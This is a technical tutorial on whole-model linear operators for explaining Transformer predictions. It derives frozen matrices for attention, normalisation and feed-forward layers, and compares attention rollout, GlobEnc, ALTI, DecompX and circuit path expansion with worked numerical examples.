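# Whole-model linear operators for explaining Transformer predictions

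## How a Transformer computes a prediction, and which steps are linear

The Transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. Given a text, such a model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. This computation takes billions of arithmetic operations and doesn't show which words in the text led to the result. A whole-model linear operator is one way to find out. For a single input, it expresses the entire computation as one linear map from the vectors that represent the input tokens to the model's output, so the output is a sum with one term per token.

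A Transformer is not a linear function, but an analyst can derive a linear map from it. The analyst runs the model once on an input (a forward pass), records the values of certain quantities the model computes, and then treats those values as constants. This is called freezing, and the resulting linear map is the frozen operator. What the operator can explain depends on which quantities the analyst freezes.

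### Linear, affine and nonlinear maps

A function $f$ from vectors to vectors is linear if $f(ax+cy)=af(x)+cf(y)$ for all vectors $x,y$ and all numbers $a,c$. Every linear function multiplies its input by a fixed matrix, $f(x)=Mx$. An affine function also adds a constant vector, the bias, so $f(x)=Mx+b$. All other functions are nonlinear.

Linear maps have two properties that matter for explanation. First, a chain of linear maps collapses into one, because the product of several matrices is again a matrix. Second, if $x=x_1+\dots+x_n$, then $f(x)=f(x_1)+\dots+f(x_n)$, so each piece of the input has a share of the output that doesn't depend on the other pieces. An affine map splits in the same way except for the bias, which belongs to no piece of the input. Nonlinear functions generally don't split this way. For example, there is no unique way to divide the product $2\times 3=6$ into a part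 due to the 2 and a part due to the 3.

### From tokens to logits

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer for machine translation, with an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation. Most language models since then have kept only the decoder, in which each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, gives an example to follow, in which Llama 3.2 3B receives the input "The bridge out of Marin is the" and assigns the highest probability to "most" as the next token.

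The model first looks up an embedding vector for each token. If $t_i$ is a vector with a 1 at the $i$-th token's vocabulary entry and zeros elsewhere, the embedding is $x_i^0=W_Et_i$, a column of 3,072 numbers in Llama 3.2 3B. This lookup is linear. The original Transformer, by Vaswani and colleagues, then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. Llama models instead bring in position later, inside attention.

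From here on each position carries a running sum, the residual stream. Every layer $l$ adds the output of an attention part and then the output of a feed-forward part:

$$x_i^{l}=x_i^{l-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_i^{l}+\mathrm{FFN}_i^{l}.$$

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) still gives this as the standard form. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes that the addition is linear, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added to it.

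Before a vector enters either part of a layer, the model normalises it. Layer normalisation has the formula

$$N(z)=\gamma\odot\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}+\beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $z$, the vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ come from training, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Subtracting the mean is linear, and so is multiplying by $\gamma$; adding $\beta$ makes the map affine. The nonlinearity lies in the division, because $\sigma$ is itself a function of $z$. Doubling $z$ doubles $\sigma$ too and leaves the output where it was, whereas a linear map would have doubled it. Llama uses a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which skips the mean and divides by the root mean square $r(z)=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_k z_k^2}$, with $d$ the length of the vector. The placement has changed since 2017. Vaswani and colleagues normalised the stream itself after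 each addition, while most large language models, as Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) note in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, normalise only the copy that goes into each part. That leaves an unbroken path of plain additions from the embedding to the last layer.

Attention is the only place where information moves between positions. It consists of several heads $h$ working side by side:

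$$\mathrm{Attn}_i=\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^{h}\,W_O^{h}W_V^{h}\,N(x_j),\qquad a_{ij}^{h}=\frac{\exp\!\big(q_i^{h}\cdot k_j^{h}/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\!\big(q_i^{h}\cdot k_m^{h}/\sqrt{d_k}\big)}.$$

The query $q_i=W_QN(x_i)$ and the key $k_j=W_KN(x_j)$ are vectors of length $d_k$, and their dot product is a score for how well position $j$ suits position $i$. The softmax, the fraction on the right, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. A head's attention map is the table of its weights $a_{ij}$. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what information passes from $j$ to $i$. Elhage and colleagues stress that this is separate from the choice of which positions supply information, which depends on the queries and keys.

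Combining the value vectors is linear once the attention weights are fixed, but computing those weights is not. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, which both depend on the input, and the softmax then adds exponentials and a division. Llama and similar models also use token positions in this step, rotating queries and keys so that each score depends on the distance between the two tokens. Word order therefore enters these models only through the nonlinear computation of the weights.

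The feed-forward part works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(z)=W_2\,\phi(W_1z).$$

Both matrices are linear, but the activation function $\phi$, which acts on each entry separately, is not. Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU, $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)$. Swish is a smoother successor, $\phi(z)=z\cdot s(z)$ with $s(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, a gated arrangement that multiplies the Swish output by a second linear function of the same input: $W_2\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_1z)\odot W_3z\big)$.

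After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the stream at the final position $n$ again and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, $\ell=W_UN(x_n^L)$. The entries of $\ell$ are the logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns them into probabilities. In the example, "most" has the highest logit. Because the unembedding is linear and the stream is a sum, the logit of "most" can be divided among the heads and feed-forward layers that contributed to the stream, with the last normalisation scale held fixed. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out this division. Dividing the same logit among the seven words of the sentence is much harder, because the output of each head and feed-forward layer is a nonlinear function of those words.

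### The form A(x)·x

The observation on which the whole subject rests is that each nonlinear step above is the product of a factor that depends on the input and something linear in the input. Each can therefore take the form $A(x)\cdot x$, a matrix that depends on the input times the input. Golden states this for activations, attention and normalisation. Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, start from the same point and speak of data-controlled linear operators. With biases set aside, the matrices are these:

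| Step | Factor that depends on the input | Matrix $A(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation of $z$ | $1/\sigma(z)$ | $\frac{1}{\sigma(z)}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,\big(I-\frac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}\big)$ |
| One attention head, from position $j$ to $i$ | $a_{ij}$ | $a_{ij}\,W_OW_V$ |
| Activation function on $z$ | $\phi(z_k)/z_k$ for each entry $k$ | diagonal matrix of these ratios |

The ratio $\phi(z)/z$ in the last row is the gate value. For ReLU, it is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative. For Swish, it is $s(z)$, which varies smoothly between 0 and 1.

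Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *The Transformer Paradigm*, describe the same structure in words. Some of a Transformer's transformations are static, meaning their parameters are fixed after training. Others are dynamic, meaning the model computes their parameters from the current input before applying them to it. Giunti and Garavaglia regard this as a different principle of inference from that of earlier networks. Whether or not they are right, the distinction helps explain freezing, which turns the dynamic transformations into static ones that hold for a single input. All the steps then multiply out into one matrix.

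Any function $f$ can be written in the form $A(x)\cdot x$ for nonzero $x$, since the matrix $f(x)x^{\top}/(x^{\top}x)$ sends $x$ to $f(x)$, so the form alone is not informative. The matrices in the table are of interest because they consist of the model's own weights and quantities it computes along the way. They still involve some choice. In SwiGLU, two factors depend on $z$, and either could be treated as the constant. Atad and colleagues acknowledge that they chose some of their decompositions, including the one for activations, for simplicity. Biases also need separate treatment. Golden works with models whose linear layers have none, and Atad and colleagues carry them along as extra terms.

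$A(x)$ is easy to confuse with the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of partial derivatives of a function $f$, with $\partial f_k/\partial x_m$ in row $k$ and column $m$. For small $\delta$, the Jacobian gives the approximation $f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J(x)\delta$. If $f(x)=Mx$, then $J(x)=M$ and $J(x)x=f(x)$, but this last equality usually fails for a nonlinear function. For example, Swish at $z=2$ outputs about 1.76. The gate value is 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 gives the output. The derivative is 1.09, because it also includes the effect of the gate changing with $z$, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18.

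For normalisation, applying the Jacobian $J(x)$ to $x$ recovers none of the output. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) gives the effect of a small change $\delta$ on a normalised vector as $\delta_\perp/r(x)$, where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of $\delta$ perpendicular to $x$. Since $x$ has no part perpendicular to itself, $J(x)x$ is zero, although the output $x/r(x)$ is not.

ReLU networks without biases or normalisation are an exception, because multiplying their ordinary Jacobian by the input reproduces the output. According to Golden, Mohan and colleagues used this property in 2019 to interpret networks that remove noise from images. The property does not hold for a full Transformer. When Golden multiplied the ordinary Jacobian of Qwen 3 14B by the embeddings of the Marin sentence, the result was far from the model's output.

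### Attribution, and why one attention map is not enough

The prediction "most" can be explained in several ways. The kind of explanation relevant to linear operators is an attribution, which divides the output among the inputs or components responsible for it. Here, it would give a number for "bridge", a number for "Marin" and so on. Atad and colleagues distinguish attributions for one particular output (why "most" and not some other word) from those that describe how the model processed the input in general, regardless of what it then predicted.

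Ferrando and colleagues describe several ways to measure how responsible a token is for the output. Some methods measure how sensitive the output is to the token, some multiply this sensitivity by the token's embedding, and some remove the token and run the model again. The last two agree for a linear function if removing a token means replacing its embedding with zeros. If a logit is $\sum_j w_j\cdot x_j$, then token $j$ contributes $w_j\cdot x_j$, which is both its derivative times its embedding and the amount the logit falls when the token is removed. For a nonlinear function, the measures can differ, and the tokens' scores need not add up to the output. In $2 \times 3$, for example, setting either factor to zero lowers the product by 6, so the two effects sum to 12. The agreement in the linear case is much of the appeal of a linear operator, but it applies to the model only to the extent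 that the frozen quantities would have stayed the same when the input changed.

The amount that position $j$ contributes to an attention head's output depends on both the weight $a_{ij}$ and the vector it multiplies. Attention maps show only the weights, so they are an incomplete attribution, even though the weights are positive and sum to one over positions, and Vaswani and colleagues noted in 2017 that many heads showed behaviour related to the structure of sentences. The omission matters a great deal in large models. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B falls on the marker that opens every text. In one head of Gemma 7B that the paper examines closely, the marker had the smallest value vector of all the tokens, so a large weight on it contributed very little to the output.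 Gu and colleagues found the same combination in Llama 3 8B, where the first token's values are much smaller than the average for the others. They also found that the average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3 in 99% of heads on ordinary text and 91% on random strings of tokens, which makes it hard to treat such weights as a sign of what the text means.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) raise a more formal difficulty in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors in a space with only as many dimensions as the head, which is 64 in BERT, the encoder model they studied. With 100 tokens, one can shift a row of weights in at least 35 independent directions while keeping its sum at one and the output exactly the same. The head did compute those particular weights in that run, but part of their pattern has no effect on anything downstream. When Brunner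 and colleagues removed that part, a conspicuous peak of attention on BERT's separator token in the middle layers disappeared.

Depth is the biggest obstacle to using attention weights as an explanation. In the first layer, position $j$ holds the embedding of token $j$, but by the fifth it holds a mixture of many tokens, so a weight on that position is no longer a weight on that token. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) tested how well attention weights reflect each word's effect on the prediction. They trained a six-layer Transformer to predict whether the verb of a sentence would be singular or plural, then blanked out each word in turn and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation between attention weights and these changes was 0.69 in the first layer, but between −0.11 and 0.29 in layers two to six. The values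 varied widely from sentence to sentence, and the model was tiny by present standards, so the exact figures may not carry over to large decoders. The mixing is also incomplete. Brunner and colleagues found that in BERT a token usually remains the largest single contributor to its own position, though its share falls with depth.

A single attention map also omits the feed-forward part and the residual addition, which keeps a position's old content even if a head gives that position no weight. Large models have hundreds or thousands of heads, each with its own map. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout combines these maps by averaging them within each layer and multiplying the averages across layers.

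## Earlier attempts to combine attention maps across layers

### Attention rollout

Multiplying attention maps across layers traces a position's content back to the input. If the last position reads from position 3 in layer two, and position 3 read from token 1 in layer one, the product of the two weights measures how much of token 1 reached the last position by that route. Abnar and Zuidema treat each weight as the proportion of information passed on. They multiply the weights along each route from a token to a position and add the products, which is the sum that matrix multiplication computes.

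To account for the residual stream, rollout mixes the identity matrix $I$ into each layer's map in equal parts:

$$\hat A^{l}=\tfrac12\bar A^{l}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{L}\,\hat A^{L-1}\cdots\hat A^{1}.$$

Here $\bar A^{l}$ is the average of the attention maps of all heads in layer $l$, and $R_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ at position $i$.

Take a decoder with two tokens and two layers. The first position can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0) in both layers. Suppose the second position's row is (0.5, 0.5) in layer one and (0.2, 0.8) in layer two. Mixing in the identity turns these rows into (0.25, 0.75) and (0.1, 0.9), and the product is

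$$R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.325&0.675\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last token's rollout is (0.325, 0.675). The first token's 0.325 is the sum of two paths. The path that stays at position 1 in layer one and moves to position 2 in layer two contributes 0.1, and the path that moves in layer one and then stays at position 2 contributes 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. Without the identity matrix, the rollout would be (0.6, 0.4), so including it to account for the residual stream changes which token has the larger weight.

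Rollout would be exact, up to a constant factor, in a model that had no normalisation or feed-forward layers and whose $H$ heads all copied vectors unchanged apart from scale, with $W_O^hW_V^h=I/H$. Real heads apply very different matrices, and averaging their maps counts a head that moves large vectors the same as one that moves almost nothing. Rollout still improved on raw weights in Abnar and Zuidema's verb task, where last-layer rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out words, against 0.29 for raw last-layer attention. They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from a position back to each token, but the computation required grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

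In a decoder, rollout favours early tokens regardless of the text, because weight that reaches the first position never leaves it. If the example had twelve layers like the first, the last token would keep only $0.75^{12}$, or about 3%, of its own score. Abnar and Zuidema, who worked with encoders, warned of this bias and advised correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

The rows of an encoder's rollout matrix $R$ can become alike even though every position can attend to every other. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total absolute difference between any two rows of $R$. When it is close to zero, every output position has nearly the same scores for the input tokens. In the Transformers they trained to predict age from metabolic measurements,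 the rows became more alike with depth. Biccari and colleagues caution that this alone is not evidence of learning, because multiplying matrices whose rows sum to one can make the rows of the product alike regardless of the task.

Rollout also never assigns negative scores. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that it cannot distinguish tokens that support a prediction from tokens that count against it, and that for an image containing a cat and a dog, it produces the same map for either class. They kept the multiplication across layers but replaced the attention weights with products of gradients and relevance scores for a chosen class, which makes the map specific to that class. The map still omits evidence against the class because they set negative products to zero before multiplying the layers.

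### From weights to vectors

A second line of work changed what a single attention map measures, at first keeping the layers separate. A head adds $a_{ij}W_OW_Vx_j$ to position $i$, so *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) replaced the weight $a_{ij}$ with the length of this vector, $\lVert a_{ij}W_OW_Vx_j\rVert$. In BERT the two measures differed greatly. The separator token received large weights but contributed little, because its transformed vectors tended to be shorter where its weights were larger (rank correlation −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was near zero. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors than rare ones, a pattern that did not appear in the attention weights.

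The next paper by the same group, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, brought in the residual connection and the normalisation that follows it. Suppose the vector entering normalisation is a sum $y=\sum_j y_j$ with one term per token. Subtracting the mean works term by term, and dividing by $\sigma(y)$ does too if every term uses the standard deviation of the full sum:

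$$N(y)=\sum_j\gamma\odot\frac{y_j-\mu(y_j)}{\sigma(y)}+\beta.$$

This is freezing applied to a normalisation scale. The split is exact, since the terms add up to the vector the model computed.

With it, Kobayashi and colleagues could measure how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions. They divided the length of the part from other positions by the sum of that length and the length of the part from the position itself. The average for BERT-base depends heavily on what the calculation includes:

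| What the calculation includes | Share from other positions |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Lengths of the weighted vectors | 85.2% |
| Attention weights mixed half and half with the identity, as in rollout | 48.6% |
| Lengths, with the residual connection | 22.3% |
| Lengths, with the residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% |

Rollout's equal mixture overstates how much BERT mixes positions, by a factor of more than two. No other constant weight would be accurate either, because the full measurement ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across tokens and layers. The weight has a large effect on the scores. In the two-token example, giving attention a fifth of the weight instead of half would change the last token's rollout to (0.136, 0.864).

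*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) combined these better maps with rollout. It extended the split to the second residual connection and second normalisation of each BERT layer, used the lengths of the resulting vectors as a map, and multiplied the maps across layers. It left out the feed-forward network's own output because it had no linear way to divide that output among tokens, so the output affected the scores only through the standard deviation in the second normalisation. Including the first normalisation without the second made the scores agree much worse with gradient-based ones than including neither.

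A vector's length has the further weakness that it ignores direction. Suppose two tokens supply (3, 0) and (−1, 0) to an output of (2, 0). By length, the second token gets a quarter of the credit, though it pulled the output the other way. ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, published at about the same time as GlobEnc, instead scores each vector $T_i(x_j)$ by how close it lies to the output $y_i$ of the attention block:

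$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\big)}.$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds absolute values, which keeps a few large entries from dominating as they would if squared. In the example, the first token now scores 1 and the second 0. ALTI then multiplies the tables of scores across layers, as rollout does. It leaves out feed-forward layers. It also gives a token that works against the output the same score as one that has no effect.

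### Bringing in the feed-forward layers

A map between positions has to account for feed-forward layers, even though they process each position separately. By the time a vector reaches a feed-forward layer, it contains information from many tokens, and the layer can amplify one token's contribution and suppress another's. Accounting for this is difficult because the activation function doesn't distribute over a sum. With ReLU, if one token contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs $\phi(1)=1$, whereas applying ReLU to each contribution separately gives $\phi(3)+\phi(-2)=3$.

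Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, divided the neuron's output with integrated gradients, an attribution method that averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. For a neuron with inputs $z_1,\dots,z_n$ from the tokens, total $s=\sum_j z_j$ and a baseline of zero, token $j$ gets

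$$z_j\int_0^1\phi'(ts)\,dt=z_j\,\frac{\phi(s)}{s},$$

because $\phi(0)=0$. The factor is the gate value. Integrated gradients, applied to a single activation in this way, therefore gives the same answer as freezing the gate. In the example the gate is 1, and the tokens receive 3 and −2, which add up to the correct output.

The resulting maps, each covering a full layer, showed that feed-forward networks change which tokens matter in both GPT-2 and BERT. These networks often strengthened links between pieces of the same word or between words in a fixed expression. The surrounding residual connections and normalisation tended to weaken these changes.

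In *DecompX*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) obtained the gate value more directly, by replacing the activation function with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the neuron's actual input and output. They acknowledge that other rules are possible. A rule that gave different tokens different slopes might describe the activation better but would need more justification.

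The larger change in DecompX was to give up rollout, which reduces each vector to a number before the next layer has acted on it. Suppose two tokens contribute equally long vectors to a position, and the next layer's value matrix maps the first to zero. Only the second token then affects what follows, but multiplying lengths gives both tokens credit. DecompX instead writes the vector at position $i$ in layer $l$ as a sum $x_i^l=\sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}^l$, with one vector per input token. It passes each of these vectors through the frozen attention, normalisation and feed-forward steps, and then through the classifier. Each token receives a positive or negative share of each class's logit, and the shares add up to that logit.

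To keep the sum exact, DecompX divides each bias among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product between the bias and each token's vector. This rule is a convention, and a different one would give different token scores with the same total. Without the biases, each token's vector is its contribution, the product of its embedding and its part of the frozen operator. DecompX computes these products without constructing the operator explicitly. Modarressi and colleagues tested it on BERT and RoBERTa but lacked the resources to try it on larger language models.

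### Exact path expansion

In 2021 Elhage and colleagues had approached the problem from the weights. They studied small Transformers with attention layers only, and set normalisation and biases aside. They write a frozen head as a tensor product $A^h\otimes W_{OV}^h$, where $A^h$ acts across positions and $W_{OV}^h=W_O^hW_V^h$ acts within each vector. A two-layer model is then a product that one can multiply out:

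$$\begin{aligned}T={}&I\otimes W_UW_E+\sum_{h}A^{h}\otimes W_UW_{OV}^{h}W_E\\&+\sum_{h_1,h_2}A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\otimes W_UW_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}W_E.\end{aligned}$$

The first term is the path straight from embedding to unembedding. The second covers paths through one head in either layer, and the last covers paths through a head $h_1$ in the first layer and a head $h_2$ in the second. Elhage and colleagues call each such pair a virtual attention head. Its attention map is the product $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$. Rollout also multiplies attention maps, but here each pair of heads keeps its own matrix for transforming the vectors, so nothing is averaged and the logits are exact.

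The expansion also separates the attention maps, which change with the input text, from matrices such as $W_UW_{OV}^hW_E$, which depend only on the weights. An analyst can read off from this matrix which output tokens a head promotes whenever it attends to a given input token. However, a model with $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers has $(1+H)^L$ paths, or about 23 trillion for twelve layers of twelve heads. Elhage and colleagues could concentrate on the shorter paths because the virtual heads mattered little to performance in the two-layer model they examined.

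"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" leaves out feed-forward layers, arguing that their activation function prevents the same linear treatment. It describes this omission as a major weakness because these layers hold about two thirds of a standard Transformer's parameters. Freezing the gates gets around the activation function, but loses the separation between weights and input-dependent values that made path expansion attractive. A frozen feed-forward layer is $W_2D_iW_1$, where $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix of the gate values at position $i$. Those values sit between the weight matrices and change with the input, so the product no longer describes the model across texts.

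A fixed matrix can't replace a feed-forward layer. In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant fitted the best linear map from input to output for each feed-forward layer of BERT, using almost 900,000 token vectors, and found that it left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained. They call the feed-forward term the "single bottleneck" in writing BERT's output as a linear combination of vectors.

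### Why a matrix over positions is too small

Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI each produce a table with one number for each pair of positions. Such a table cannot represent the whole model, even with every nonlinear factor frozen. The frozen model computes $y_i=\sum_jM_{ij}x_j$, where $x_j$ has $d$ entries, or channels, and each $M_{ij}$ is a $d\times d$ matrix. A table of numbers $r_{ij}$ would be enough only if every $M_{ij}$ were equal to $r_{ij}$ times one common matrix.

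A single attention head without the residual connection meets this condition, since $M_{ij}=a_{ij}W_OW_V$. Two heads together can violate it. For example, if one head copies the first channel of token 1 to the last position and the other copies the second channel of token 2, the weights on the two tokens are (1, 0) for the first output channel and (0, 1) for the second. No single pair of weights is correct for both channels, and the average, (0.5, 0.5), is wrong for both.

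Feed-forward layers add a mixture of a different kind. With its residual connection and frozen gates, such a layer multiplies the vector at position $k$ by $G_k=I+W_2D_kW_1$. This moves nothing between positions, but it mixes the channels, and does so differently at each position because the gates differ. Now put the layer between two attention layers with blocks $M^{(1)}_{kj}$ and $M^{(2)}_{ik}$. The path from token $j$ to position $i$ becomes

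$$M_{ij}=\sum_kM^{(2)}_{ik}\,G_k\,M^{(1)}_{kj}.$$

Information passing through position $k$ undergoes channel mixing specific to that position before the next attention layer moves it on. So in general, no common matrix factors out of the sum, and each pair of positions needs its own $d\times d$ block.

Atad and colleagues say they use a tensor with four indices because of this combined mixing across positions and channels. The tensor has one entry for every pairing of an input position and channel with an output position and channel. For $n$ positions and $d$ channels, it has $n^2d^2$ entries, whereas a table over positions alone has $n^2$. With seven tokens and the 3,072 channels of Llama 3.2 3B, the table has 49 entries and the full tensor about 462 million. One can still reduce the block for each pair of positions to a single number for display, but only after multiplying the layers together.

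## Building one linear operator for a whole Transformer

To build the frozen operator, an analyst writes a matrix for each part of the Transformer, leaving out biases at first, and multiplies the matrices in the order the model applies the parts.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, proved by induction that this works at any depth. The input vectors are linear functions of themselves. If the vectors entering a linear layer, an attention layer, a residual connection, a normalisation or a ReLU are linear combinations of the inputs and the biases, then so are the vectors leaving it. Every vector $h$ inside the model therefore has the form

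$$h=\sum_i W_i\,x_i+\sum_l W_l^{B}\,b_l,$$

where the $x_i$ are the input vectors, the $b_l$ are the model's bias parameters, and the matrices $W_i$ and $W_l^B$ hold for one input only.

Yang and colleagues worked with ReLU. RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, uses the smooth activation function GELU, so they had to replace GELU with ReLU and fine-tune the model before they could explain it. Byung-Doh Oh's decomposition for decoder models, summarised in Ohio State University's *Clippers 2/7*, has a similar condition. It is exact if the activation function is piecewise linear. Atad and colleagues use the ratio $\phi(z)/z$ for any activation function, so they don't need to change the model. They also write out the whole operator as one explicit matrix.

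### Stacking the tokens into one vector

Atad and colleagues arrange the $n$ token vectors as the rows of an $n\times d$ matrix $X$. Attention maps multiply $X$ from the left to mix positions, while weight matrices multiply it from the right to mix channels. The earlier formulas used column vectors, so the weight matrices here are the transposes of the earlier ones, with $W_v=W_V^{\top}$ and $W_o=W_O^{\top}$.

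To express both kinds of mixing with a single matrix, they stack the columns of $X$ into one vector of length $nd$, written $\mathrm{vec}(X)$. The matrix that acts on this vector is a Kronecker product. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, define the Kronecker product $B\otimes A$ as the block matrix in which a copy of $A$, multiplied by the entry, replaces each entry of $B$. For any $A$ and $B$ of suitable size,

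$$\mathrm{vec}(AXB)=(B^{\top}\otimes A)\,\mathrm{vec}(X).$$

Suppose two tokens have two channels each, $A$ is an attention map, and $B$ swaps the channels:

$$X=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Then $\mathrm{vec}(X)=(1,3,2,4)$, with the first channel of both tokens followed by the second channel of both. The Kronecker product is

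$$B^{\top}\otimes A=\begin{pmatrix}0&A\\A&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and multiplying it by $\mathrm{vec}(X)$ gives $(2,\,3.5,\,1,\,2.5)$. Computing $AXB$ directly gives a table with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(3.5, 2.5)$, which has the same columns.

The derivation needs two more rules. If a matrix $M$ mixes only channels, the matrix on the left is the identity, so $\mathrm{vec}(XM)=(M^{\top}\otimes I)\,\mathrm{vec}(X)$. If a table $H$ multiplies $X$ entry by entry, then $\mathrm{vec}(H\odot X)=\mathrm{diag}(\mathrm{vec}(H))\,\mathrm{vec}(X)$, where $\mathrm{diag}(\mathrm{vec}(H))$ is the diagonal matrix of the entries of $H$.

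An operator on $\mathrm{vec}(X)$ is an $nd \times nd$ matrix with the same entries as the four-index tensor. The weight from channel $c$ of token $j$ to channel $k$ of position $i$ is in column $(c-1)n+j$ and row $(k-1)n+i$.

### A matrix for each part of a layer

For attention, let $A_h$ be the attention map of head $h$. The head computes $A_hXW_{v,h}W_{o,h}$, so the first rule gives

$$\mathcal A=\sum_h (W_{v,h}W_{o,h})^{\top}\otimes A_h .$$

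The queries and keys affect this matrix only through $A_h$. The block connecting token $j$ to position $i$ is $\sum_h a_{ij}^h W_O^hW_V^h$, the same expression as before. Each head contributes one Kronecker product, but the sum over several heads generally can't be written as a single Kronecker product.

Normalisation also gives a single Kronecker product:

$$\mathcal N=\Big[\big(I-\tfrac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}\big)\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\Big]^{\top}\otimes\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac1\sigma\right).$$

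The left factor, which is the same for every text, subtracts the mean and applies the trained weights $\gamma$. The right factor contains the frozen scales, one for each position. Each scale includes the small constant that models usually add to the variance, before taking its square root, to avoid division by zero. For RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, the matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\otimes\mathrm{diag}(1/r)$.

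For a feed-forward layer with weights $M_1$ and $M_2$, let $Z=XM_1$ be the table of inputs to the activation function. The matrix for the layer is

$$\mathcal M=(M_2^{\top}\otimes I)\,\Psi\,(M_1^{\top}\otimes I),\qquad \Psi=\mathrm{diag}\Big(\mathrm{vec}\big[\phi(Z)/Z\big]\Big),$$

with the division taken entry by entry. $\Psi$ has one gate value for every neuron at every position. Where an entry of $Z$ is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined, but for the usual activation functions $\phi(0)=0$, and any finite gate value then gives the correct output.

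$\Psi$ would be a Kronecker product only if every gate value were the product of one number for the position and one for the neuron. Gate values in a trained model don't generally have this form, which is the algebraic reason a table over positions is too small even for a model with one head per layer.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), an earlier version of "Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models", handles SwiGLU by freezing the entire output of the Swish branch and letting the input act through the linear branch. In the notation above, with $M_3$ as the weights of the linear branch, the diagonal matrix contains the values of $\mathrm{Swish}(XM_1)$, and $M_3$ replaces $M_1$ on the right. Freezing the linear branch and the gate values of Swish instead would give a different operator with the same output.

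Including a part's residual connection changes its matrix from $\mathcal G$ to $\mathcal I+\mathcal G$, where $\mathcal I$ is the identity matrix of size $nd$.

### From one layer to the whole model

The order of multiplication depends on where the model normalises. In the original Transformer and BERT, normalisation follows each residual addition (post-norm), and the matrix for layer $l$ is

$$\mathcal T^{l}=\mathcal N_2^{l}\,(\mathcal M^{l}+\mathcal I)\,\mathcal N_1^{l}\,(\mathcal A^{l}+\mathcal I).$$

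The rightmost factor acts first. Most current language models normalise the input to each part instead (pre-norm), so

$$\mathcal T^{l}=(\mathcal I+\mathcal M^{l}\mathcal N_2^{l})\,(\mathcal I+\mathcal A^{l}\mathcal N_1^{l}).$$

Multiplying out the pre-norm form gives four terms:

$$\mathcal T^{l}=\mathcal I+\mathcal A^{l}\mathcal N_1^{l}+\mathcal M^{l}\mathcal N_2^{l}+\mathcal M^{l}\mathcal N_2^{l}\mathcal A^{l}\mathcal N_1^{l}.$$

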